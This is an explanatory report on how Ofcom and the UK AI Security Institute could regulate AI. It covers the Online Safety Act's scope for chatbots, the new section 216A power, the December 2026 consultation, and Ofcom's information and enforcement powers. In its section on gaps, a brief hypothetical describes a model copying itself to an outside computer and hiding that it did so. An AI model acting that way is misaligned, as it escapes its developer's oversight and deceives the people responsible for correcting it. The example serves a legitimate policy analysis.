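# Ofcom, the AI Security Institute and who would enforce a UK frontier AI law

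## What Ofcom and the AI Security Institute are

Ofcom is the UK's independent communications regulator. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom can demand information from those services and fine them. Its powers apply to an AI model mostly when the model is part of such a service. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the government. Its scientists test the most advanced AI models, often before public release, but they cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. As of December 2026, no UK Act places duties on the developers of those models, so neither body has such duties to enforce.

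### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Someone who asks the newest version of Google's Gemini to rewrite a letter is using one. An email spam filter is not a frontier model, because it does only one narrow job. The limit moves quickly, and a model that was at the frontier two years ago would be far behind it now. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, cited the Institute's tests of frontier models on cyber tasks. Since late 2024, the tasks that the models could finish reliably had doubled in length every five months. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

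An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might ask a chatbot for help in making a poison, in two hundred different wordings, and count the refusals. The count covers those two hundred wordings, and the next one may still succeed. The Institute's founding paper conceded as much: DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the Institute until July 2026.)

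Under point-of-use regulation, each sector's regulator oversees how AI is used in that sector, rather than how developers build the models. If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank's lending, regardless of who built the model. Britain has followed this approach since a 2023 government White Paper, and Ofcom's work on AI under the Online Safety Act largely fits it.

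### Ofcom

Ofcom is a statutory regulator, like Britain's energy and water regulators. Parliament sets its duties and powers in Acts. Within those limits, Ofcom decides which companies to investigate and what penalty to impose, and ministers do not decide individual cases.

Ofcom cannot add to its own powers when they prove too weak. It needs a court order to cut off sites that break the law, and Oliver Griffiths, its head of online safety, listed changes he would like to the rules for doing so in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair earlier in 2026, told MPs in October that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it had "hit the limits of the Act" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

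Ministers keep considerable influence over the regime as a whole. The Secretary of State appoints Ofcom's chair. DSIT's *Communications Act 2003* (2026), a report to Parliament, lists other ways ministers used their powers in the year to December 2025. In February 2025 the Secretary of State set the thresholds that decide which online services carry additional duties. In March the department made regulations to start a duty on services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but it revoked them in October before the duty began. In December the list of priority offences, the crimes against which services must take proactive steps, was enlarged, with additions including cyberflashing and the encouragement of serious self-harm. The Secretary of State also issued a statement of strategic priorities for online safety, to which Ofcom "must have regard", meaning that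 it must consider the priorities but is not obliged to follow them.

Ofcom writes the codes of practice, which set out measures by which a service can meet its duties, and a minister lays them before Parliament. As online safety minister, Ian Murray laid one new code and amendments to four others in November (*Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). The Act also lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to change a draft code, on grounds such as national security.

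Outside these formal powers, ministers have to ask Ofcom to act. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State at DSIT, wrote to ask for Ofcom's support in quickly introducing new restrictions on children's use of social media. Melanie Dawes (2026), Ofcom's chief executive, replied that her staff were ready to work closely with officials and had already begun work on age checks. She added that Ofcom would keep prioritising enforcement of the existing protections. A regulator is presumably slow to refuse such a request from a minister, but Ofcom still decided what to enforce and against whom.

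Under the Online Safety Act, a company that Ofcom has penalised can appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Companies can also ask the High Court to review whether Ofcom acted lawfully. Cheshire told the MPs that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers facing fifty from Meta, TikTok and X. He had also heard, before he took the post, that people thought Ofcom was slow and legalistic. The litigation probably contributes to that reputation, because a regulator that expects a legal challenge has to prepare each case to withstand one.

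The Office of Communications Act 2002 created Ofcom, and the Communications Act 2003 gave it the work of five earlier regulators of telecoms, television, radio and the airwaves. It took on postal services in 2011. Ofcom later ran a limited regime for video-sharing platforms, which ended in July 2025 when the Online Safety Act fully replaced it. Cheshire described the old Ofcom as a place to put telecoms competition and broadcasting standards, and said online safety had "totally transformed" the regulator within three years.

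The Online Safety Act took more than four years to make. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Sir Jeremy Wright recalled being culture secretary when the government produced its online harms White Paper in 2019, and Damian Collins recalled chairing the committee of both Houses that examined the draft bill. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. The bill was already before Parliament when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its categories suit social media and search engines better than they suit chatbots, some of which fall outside the Act.

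### The AI Security Institute

The Institute has no Act of its own. Ministers created it and can rename it, move it, change its priorities or close it without a vote in Parliament.

The AI Security Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 to study the safety of advanced AI. That November, the government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. DSIT's founding paper gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to research AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers on a voluntary basis. DSIT also wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe.

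The Institute took its current name in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement, Peter Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State at DSIT, said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. He listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. He said that freedom of speech, bias and discrimination were not the centre of the Institute's work, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination.

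The claim of continuity is only partly right. The 2023 paper covered weapons, cyber-crime and loss of human control over AI, and Kyle's statement kept loss of control as a concern. But the paper also made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for evaluation, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. Kyle needed only a written statement to move the emphasis away from those subjects. The same ease of change let the government turn the taskforce into the Institute within a year, and it would let a minister who disliked the Institute's findings redirect its work just as fast.

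The Institute is close to ministers. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became the Institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. This closeness is an advantage for a research body whose purpose is to inform the government. A similar dual role would look odd at Ofcom, which has to be seen to judge companies without direction from Downing Street.

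The Institute has no legal power and relies instead on its expertise and on being listened to. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it had more than 100 technical staff, who were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that ministers had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government to keep the Institute's access to models before release. A legal right of access would have made those talks largely unnecessary.

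The Institute can get an immediate hearing from the Prime Minister, as it did in November 2026 with a letter that placed no obligations on companies. On 29 November, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. The Prime Minister read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported that he also used the session to call on other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

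In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors. Narayan argued that laws need expert institutions behind them and praised the Institute as one. Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a statutory right to enter mills, the Institute's scientists have no such right at AI companies.

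### Which ministers they answer to

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out where most of that work went. James Ball (2026) adds in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that one department now has sole oversight of Ofcom, which two departments had previously shared.

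| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom and online safety | DSIT and the culture department | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Lisa Nandy, Secretary of State |
| AI Security Institute and AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Kanishka Narayan, Minister for Artificial Intelligence |
| Science and emerging technology sectors | DSIT and the business department | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary |

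For Ofcom, the change was mainly one of personnel. British Acts generally give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so ministers can reorganise government departments without changing a regulator's powers. The Privy Council (2026) recorded Nandy's affirmation on 21 July under her new title, followed by both old portfolios, culture and science, in brackets.

The Institute's position is harder to follow because official pages describe it differently. According to the fact sheet, it is moving to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the same move as one to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The business and science department is also involved because Narayan holds a joint post there. The House of Commons'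 *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a September letter addressed to him at both departments, in which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. In the autumn the Institute's website still presented it as a directorate of DSIT, as did the page that carried its directors' letter in November, four months after that description had gone out of date.

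In July, Ball doubted whether the AI minister would have day-to-day charge of much AI policy. Narayan has since acted as the responsible minister for the Institute, at least, reporting on its work to Parliament in September and October. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. The AI Taskforce carries out the government's AI strategy from the same central office. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister.

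Until July, the Secretary of State at DSIT was responsible for both the Institute and online safety. Those responsibilities are now split between Nandy and Narayan, so a bill that gave Ofcom new powers over frontier models, or that drew on both Ofcom and the Institute, would need the agreement of two departments before it reached Parliament.

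## Which AI services the Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom can enforce the Online Safety Act only against regulated services, meaning online services that have duties under the Act. The Act has no category for AI, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot meets a definition meant for another kind of service. Chatbots that meet none of these definitions are left out, which matters more as chatbot use grows. Two thirds of adults use them, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

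### The scope test

To be covered by the Online Safety Act 2023, a social media site or search engine must first have a link to the United Kingdom. It has one if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also has one if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The company's location is irrelevant, so a two-person firm in Canada with few British users could still owe duties if its forum posed such a risk. The Act does not define a "significant number", and Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* leaves each provider to explain its own judgement.

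The service must then fit at least one of three categories.

A user-to-user service lets one user encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared there. Facebook and Reddit are examples, and so is a game in which players can message each other. A service qualifies if users are able to share content this way, even if none of them does, and however small a part of the service the shared content makes up.

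A search service is, or includes, a search engine, which the Act defines as a tool for searching more than one website or database. Google qualifies, but the search box on a shop's website does not, because it searches only that shop's products.

The third category consists of services whose own provider publishes or displays pornographic images, video or audio, but not text alone. If users upload the pornography, the site is a user-to-user service. Section 79 extends the category to pornography that the provider's automated tools put on the service, so in this one area Parliament provided for machine-made content in 2023. To have a UK link, a service in this category must have a significant number of UK users or treat the UK as a target market, and a risk of harm is not enough.

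The Act's main duties, on illegal content and protecting children, apply to user-to-user and search services. Pornography providers must use highly effective age checks to keep children out, but this category carries no duty to look for illegal content.

Some services that fit a category are still exempt, including email and text messaging, internal business tools, services that public bodies provide as part of their public functions, and services that schools provide for education. A chatbot that a bank offers only to its own staff would normally be exempt as an internal tool. Ofcom estimates that the Act could still cover more than 100,000 services, most of them based overseas.

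### Four AI products

Ofcom explained how it applies these definitions to AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (8 November 2024). Lindsey Fussell, then interim head of online safety, wrote that several recent incidents had raised questions about the Act. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In the week before the letter, Ofcom had also learned that users of a chatbot platform had built "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, British teenagers whose deaths had already shaped the debate about children's safety online.

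The table applies the test to four kinds of product. It assumes that each has a link to the UK and that none can produce pornography.

| Product | Can users encounter each other's content? | Can it search several websites? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside a social network | Yes | Not necessarily | Covered, as part of a user-to-user service |
| Platform where users build and share characters | Yes | Not necessarily | Covered, as a user-to-user service |
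| Chatbot that searches the web | Not necessarily | Yes | Covered, as a search service |
| Standalone chatbot | No | No | Not covered |

When a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, the law treats it the same as a photograph the user took, whether the user made it with the network's own chatbot or elsewhere. Ofcom gave the example of deepfake material used for fraud, which the network must handle like any other fraudulent post. A group chat where several people talk to one chatbot is also a user-to-user service.

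A user of a character platform might design a chatbot that imitates a film star and add it to a public library, where other people can talk to it. Ofcom regards any text or images the chatbot produces as user-generated content, even though no human composed them. Under this interpretation, the Act would cover the platform that hosted chatbot clones of children if it let users talk to each other's creations.

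A chatbot that searches the web is a search service because it searches more than one site. Ofcom's example was a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

The Online Safety Act does not cover a standalone chatbot, such as a companion app, that answers one user from its own model and does not search the live internet, let users share its output or display pornographic images. The app is not a user-to-user service, because nobody on it encounters content from another user. A bot can count as a user under the Act, but not when the provider of the service controls it. Even a million British customers would not bring the app under the Act, because the UK link matters only for a service that fits one of the Act's categories, which are user-to-user services, search services and services that display pornographic content.

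This makes the law sensitive to small changes in a product. The companion app would come within the Act if it added a page where customers could post their favourite conversations, and would fall outside it again if it removed the page, although the chatbot would be just as likely to encourage self-harm. The pornography category works better in this respect, because a company that avoids it by blocking pornographic output has at least removed the material the rule is about. Lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, pointed to Ofcom guidance under which a provider can stay out of that category by using safeguards such as keyword blockers.

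In its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published on 18 December 2025, Ofcom wrote that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. The last condition is slightly loose, because the statutory category of pornographic content leaves out text. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that writes erotic stories but makes no images, video or audio, although such stories are pornographic in the ordinary sense.

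The letter and the explainer give Ofcom's interpretation of the Act and cannot widen it. Companies can use them to judge how Ofcom is likely to act, but a tribunal or court could read the definitions differently. The Act's limits soon affected enforcement. Early in 2026 Ofcom was investigating the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but in February it decided not to investigate xAI, the company that provides Grok as a separate app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, has discussed this decision.

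### Doubtful cases

Lawyers are unsure how far the Act's duties go, even for chatbots that seem to fall within it. The law firm Winston Taylor discusses the difficulties in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026).

The Act is harder to apply when a social network runs the chatbot itself. The network's duties concern content from users, and a chatbot that the network controls is not a user. If the chatbot privately tells a teenager how to hide an eating disorder, the network is a regulated service and may have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment, but Winston Taylor questioned whether the chatbot's answer is content on which the network must act. If it is not, the gap extends beyond standalone chatbots to chatbots inside services that Ofcom already regulates.

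A chatbot may have no index of the web and instead send its queries to another company's search engine. Winston Taylor asked whether such a chatbot is a search service or merely a user of one. Under section 229 of the Act, a service does not "include" a search engine if someone else controls the engine and does not control the rest of the service. The Act's wording probably favours treating the chatbot as a search service, because section 226 defines the provider as whoever controls the operations that let people make search requests and that generate the responses, and a chatbot company usually controls both. Ofcom also already counts sites that buy their index from a larger search engine, such as DuckDuckGo, as search services.

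A chatbot that is a search service may still produce much content that the search duties do not cover. Those duties apply to what the search engine presents in response to a search request. If a user asks the chatbot to draw a picture and the model does so without searching, the picture would probably fall outside them.

The hardest problem is criminal intent. Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to an offence, and most offences have a mental element, meaning that the person must have intended or known something. A chatbot that urges a user towards suicide has no intention that a court would recognise, and its maker may have tried to prevent the reply. Under section 59, content can still amount to an offence if a bot produced it. Winston Taylor read that provision as dealing with the act and leaving the mental element open. The doubt is probably less serious for child sexual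 abuse images, where the offence depends largely on the image itself, than for fraud or encouraging suicide.

The Act can also treat similar-looking companion apps differently. Winston Taylor compared Replika, where each user has a private artificial partner, with Girlfriend GPT, where users can share the characters they make. It concluded that this sharing appeared to make Girlfriend GPT's platform a user-to-user service, while Replika was closer to a single-player game.

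### The power to close the gap

On 10 December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector, and asked them to identify any gaps concerning chatbots, according to Hersey's *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (2025). Ofcom's explainer described such a gap on 18 December. After the Grok images, the government announced on 16 February 2026 that it would move quickly to bring chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

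The government used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The law firm CMS identified the relevant text as amendment 429A. On 18 March, the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government favoured regulation instead of prosecution. The bill became law on 29 April, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* recorded, and the government's power took effect the same day.

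Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content. The Secretary of State can also use it to reduce the risk of harm from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse offences.

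An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only a small part of it does so. The definition covers ChatGPT, companion apps and the help chatbot on a furniture shop's website. Ministers can therefore exempt particular kinds of service, or set different rules for different kinds.

Regulations could give AI services the same illegal content duties as social networks, or similar ones. They could require the services to report child sexual abuse material, deal with fraudulent advertisements and pay fees to Ofcom. They could also give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose penalties. For services based abroad, the regulations must use the same kind of UK link as the existing Act. Ministers may rewrite the provision on content from bots, which would let them settle the argument over criminal intent.

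Lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power. Such powers are often controversial because Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers to deal with AI content. The objection is partly fair, since ministers could amend so much of the Online Safety Act. But they can use the power only for its two purposes, and section 216A forbids them to change the Act's definition of harm.

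### The December 2026 consultation

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. In DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said that families should have the same protection from illegal content wherever it is. The department noted that chatbots posing similar risks can have different protections under current law. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that ministers were asking how to close the gap, not whether to.

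The proposals cover much more than chatbots. DCMS listed image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf, usually called agents. An agent might send emails or buy goods. It could help a fraudster by contacting victims as well as writing the messages, and the second purpose of the power, which concerns the use of AI services for crime, is wide enough to cover both. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also mentioned code generators and said the government wanted views on targeted exemptions.

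According to Reuters, the government proposes a new category of AI services regulated by Ofcom. That looks sounder than stretching the definition of a user-to-user service, because nobody would need to ask whether a chatbot is a user or whether a particular answer came from a search.

Under the plans DCMS described, providers in the new category would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services would produce illegal content. Ofcom could investigate providers that failed to do so and fine them on the same scale as other regulated services. The risks the government has named include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

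The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires the government to report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it has laid draft regulations by then. It will almost certainly have to report, because the consultation will still be open.

The duties may not take effect as soon as Parliament approves the regulations. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its first duties on illegal content began only in December 2024, when Ofcom published its final guidance and codes. Ofcom could move faster this time by adapting those documents, but parts of them will need substantial changes. The existing codes rely heavily on taking down illegal posts, and a private chatbot conversation has no post to take down. Until the duties begin, a standalone chatbot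 will remain outside the Act.

### What the new duties could not reach

The power concerns illegal content and crime, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. A companion app that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it, or agrees with a user's delusions, may not break any criminal law. Social networks and search engines also have duties about lawful content that is harmful to children, but section 216A does not list those among the duties ministers can extend to AI services. The News International reported that the government was planning separate restrictions for under-18s, including compulsory breaks in use and a ban on sexual interactions with chatbots.

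The power would be even harder to apply to a frontier model that its developer has not yet released. An AI service must be an internet service, which the Act defines as a service made available by means of the internet. A model being tested in a company's laboratory is not available to the public. The developer's staff may use it, but the Act does not count a provider's staff as users when they are doing the provider's business. The directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister in November about internal work of this kind, in which companies use AI to build their next models.

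The regulations could affect a model shortly before its release. Under section 9 of the Online Safety Act, a user-to-user service must carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its design or operation. Ministers could copy that duty for AI services. A company would then have to consider the risk of illegal content before it put a new model behind an existing chatbot, and might decide to retrain the model or add filters. But the company would do the assessment itself and would not need Ofcom's approval to go ahead. The assessment would also not have to cover capabilities other than producing illegal content or helping with crime.

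The Crime and Policing Act does contain rules that apply during development, but they are narrow criminal offences. Stephenson Harwood noted that it is now a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Making such a tool is an offence even before anyone uses it. Parliament can therefore legislate for the development stage, but this offence depends on a tool's specific harmful purpose, and a frontier model has thousands of uses.

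Some of the dangers that the Institute studies would fall partly within the new duties. If a public chatbot explained to a terrorist how to make a chemical weapon, the provider might well have failed to reduce the risk of a priority offence. Ofcom could then ask what the company had done to prevent such answers. It would be examining a service already on the market and the company that provides it, which may not have built the model. A small firm can run a companion app on a model that it rents from a large developer. If the regulations cover only "user-facing" services, as The News International called them, the duties would fall on the small firm. The definition of an AI service seems wide enough to let ministers include the developer's online supply of the model to other businesses.

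Loss of control falls further outside the scheme. Suppose a developer finds during an internal test that a model has copied itself to an outside computer and tried to hide having done so. The developer has not offered the model to anyone as a service, and nobody has used it to commit a priority offence. The copying itself causes no harm under the Act, because section 234 defines harm as physical or psychological, and ministers cannot change that definition by regulations. Ofcom would have no power under this scheme to make the developer report the event or stop the test. Only a new Act of Parliament could give that power to Ofcom or any other body.

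## What Ofcom can demand from a company and how it enforces

Ofcom has wide powers under the Online Safety Act to obtain information, including from some companies that owe no duties under the Act. Its powers to change what a company does are narrower. It must follow a fixed procedure before fining anyone, and only a court can cut a service off from its customers.

### How a case proceeds

A platform where users design chatbot characters and share them with each other, for example, is a user-to-user service under the Act. Section 9 requires its provider to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and section 11 requires it to assess the risks to children if they are likely to use the platform. If the characters can produce images, a competent assessment would cover the risk that people will use them to make sexual pictures of classmates or celebrities. The provider must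 then take proportionate steps against the risks.

Ofcom can demand these assessments after they are done and press companies to improve them, but it does not approve them in advance. Snapchat overhauled its illegal content assessment under pressure from Ofcom, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*.

A provider that adopts the relevant measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as meeting the duty. It can protect users in another way, but it must then show that its approach is good enough. Ofcom keeps adding measures. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced tougher rules on that material in November.

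If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can open an investigation, and section 105 then requires the provider to co-operate fully. Ofcom gathers most of its evidence through information notices. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

Once Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that the provider has broken a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention under section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The notice must give Ofcom's reasons and the amount of any proposed fine. The provider can reply with arguments and evidence, which Ofcom must consider before it makes a final decision, called a confirmation decision.

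A confirmation decision can impose a penalty, order the company to take particular steps, or both. Under section 133, those steps must concern the service in the UK or as it affects UK users. Ofcom could make the character platform refuse certain image requests from British users, but could not impose the same rule for Americans. Under section 134, if a company's risk assessment missed a serious risk, Ofcom can require the company to act as if the assessment had found it, although the company still chooses the measures. The character platform could not delay dealing with undressed images on the grounds that it was still rewriting its assessment.

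If a company ignores the ordered steps, Ofcom can impose a daily penalty or a further fine, and can ask a court for an injunction. If the steps concern child sexual abuse material or certain duties to protect children, ignoring them without a reasonable excuse is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The decision must explain the company's right to appeal to the Upper Tribunal under section 168.

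### The information powers

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety functions. Ofcom must send the recipient a notice explaining why it wants the information and when it is due. The notice can cover documents held abroad and require the recipient to generate information that does not exist yet. Ofcom could require a chatbot company to hand over complaints, conversation logs, the hidden instructions the company gives its model, and the results of its own safety tests.

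Each demand must be proportionate, and the company can withhold legally privileged material, which might include its lawyers' review of an incident. The words "any information" might cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Ofcom would struggle to show that it needed them because it could make the company run tests instead.

Under section 100(5)(f), Ofcom can require information from anyone who appears to it to have that information, even if they don't run a regulated service. If a small companion app rents its model from a large developer, Ofcom could ask the developer what it knew about the model's tendency to produce abuse images. Section 100 also lists research on online safety as a purpose, so Ofcom could probably question the maker of a standalone chatbot for a published report. The information must still relate to online safety, and an unreleased model's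 potential to escape its developer's control would be very hard to connect with any of Ofcom's functions under the Act.

Section 101 gives Ofcom a related power when a coroner is investigating a child's death. Ofcom can require a regulated service to explain what the child saw on it, how the child came to see it and what the child did in response. For a chatbot platform, that could mean the child's conversations. The power does not cover someone just because they have the information, so it would normally not cover a standalone chatbot, the kind most likely to hold long private conversations.

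Ofcom can also order a company to test its system, and section 100(3) lets Ofcom's staff watch remotely in real time, on at least seven days' notice. The February 2025 version of Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* explains how this would work. Ofcom would usually set the criteria for the test data, and might supply the data itself through a password-protected transfer. The company's employees would run the test, preferably on a separate test server, while Ofcom watched by screen sharing. In most cases the company would hand over totals or percentages rather than individual results. Ofcom can use this power even if the company has no premises in Britain.

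Ofcom could require a company to send its chatbot a thousand requests for undressed images and report how many it refused. It could order the same test again after the company had changed its filters. The results would be good evidence about a known problem, but this kind of test would be a poor way to find new ones. A skilled tester looks for new problems by choosing each question based on the last answer, but Ofcom wrote that it did not expect to require open-ended tests and could not control the service directly. It also expects to discuss the test with the company beforehand, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare its system.

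The power to watch remotely covers service providers and companies that provide an "ancillary service", meaning one that helps provide a regulated service. The Act's examples include payment firms and advertising networks. A developer that supplies the model behind a companion app also seems to fit the definition, since the app could not work without a model.

Under section 104 Ofcom can obtain a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or requires the company to appoint. The company pays in either case, and its staff, former staff and relevant contractors must give the expert any help reasonably needed. Ofcom's guidance mentions technically complex subjects on which Ofcom may lack specialists, and AI would often qualify. An independent laboratory could examine why a chatbot's safeguards failed and recommend repairs, which would give Ofcom far more information than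 a percentage score on a fixed test. Ofcom can use the power only to check compliance with duties under the Act, so it could not commission a general study of how dangerous a model is.

During an investigation, section 106 lets Ofcom summon the provider's current and former directors and employees to answer questions. These could include an engineer who had warned about a filter, or the manager who released the product despite the warning. But the people who built a model often work for a different company from the service's provider. In a case about X, section 106 would cover an engineer at xAI, which develops Grok, only if the engineer also worked for X's provider or had done so in the past. Otherwise, Ofcom would have to send xAI an information notice or rely on the wider duty to help a skilled person.

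Schedule 12 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom enter business premises that a provider uses for a regulated service, after seven days' notice, to inspect documents and equipment and watch the service operate. Ofcom can also carry out an audit after 28 days' notice, which can include demonstrations of algorithms and voluntary interviews with staff. If a company refuses entry, or if giving notice would defeat the purpose of the visit, Ofcom can ask a magistrate for a warrant, which permits search, seizure and reasonable force.

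"Premises" means premises in the United Kingdom, so Ofcom cannot inspect a data centre in Texas. But a warrant for a London office covers electronic information that people can access from the building. If staff there can open the company's internal safety reports on their laptops, Ofcom could require copies, even if the files are stored abroad.

Parliament attached criminal offences to these powers. The table gives the maximum sentences in England and Wales.

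| Conduct | Provision | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider fails to answer an information notice | Section 109(1) | Fine |
| Provider knowingly or recklessly gives false information, or deliberately hides or destroys it | Section 109(3) to (5) | Two years in prison |
| Named senior manager fails to take reasonable steps to prevent either of these | Section 110 | The same as for the underlying offence, so a fine or two years |
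| Person refuses an interview, or lies in one | Section 112(2) and (3) | Fine |
| Provider ignores an audit notice | Section 111(1) | Fine |
| Person obstructs an entry, inspection or audit | Schedule 12, paragraph 18 | Two years in prison |

Lying to Ofcom in a written answer can lead to prison, but telling the same lie in an interview can lead only to a fine. The penalty for not replying is lighter than the penalty for lying, so a company with something serious to hide has a reason not to reply. Ofcom can counter this by requiring a provider to name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer.

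Failing to answer a notice, or answering it falsely, is an offence only for providers of the kinds of service the Act covers. A model developer that has merely supplied such a provider commits no offence under section 109 by ignoring a notice, but Ofcom can still take civil action against it and impose a penalty.

### Fines

The maximum fine under Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage becomes the higher figure once revenue passes £180 million. A large technology company with qualifying revenue of £20 billion in its latest accounting year could therefore face a fine of up to £2 billion. A start-up with revenue of £5 million could in theory face a fine of £18 million, more than three times its annual revenue.

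If Ofcom combines a single fine with a daily one, the cap applies to both together. If companies in a group are jointly liable, the cap depends on the group's revenue. Ofcom decides the revenue figure if the company disputes it, subject to any appeal. It also uses that figure to charge regulated companies for the cost of its work, as SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains. Griffiths told peers that Ofcom now had the revenue figures for the big companies. The fine will normally be well below the maximum, because Ofcom weighs aggravating and mitigating factors.

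### Cutting off payments or access

Some companies will ignore any fine. For them the Act provides court orders that Ofcom calls business disruption measures.

A service restriction order, under section 144, requires other businesses to stop dealing with a service. A court can order a payment firm to stop processing the service's subscriptions, an advertising network to withdraw its adverts, or a search engine to remove the service from results. Ofcom must show that the provider has broken a duty and is still breaking it. It must also show a further ground, such as that the provider has ignored a confirmation decision or that the risk of harm is too serious to wait for one. The court then decides whether the order is appropriate and proportionate, considering the rights of everyone involved, including the service's users.

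An access restriction order under section 146 requires internet providers to block a service or app stores to remove it. Ofcom must show that a service restriction order, which cuts off money and publicity, has failed to prevent significant harm or probably would fail. Sections 145 and 147 allow interim versions of both orders when a breach is likely and the danger is too great to wait for proof.

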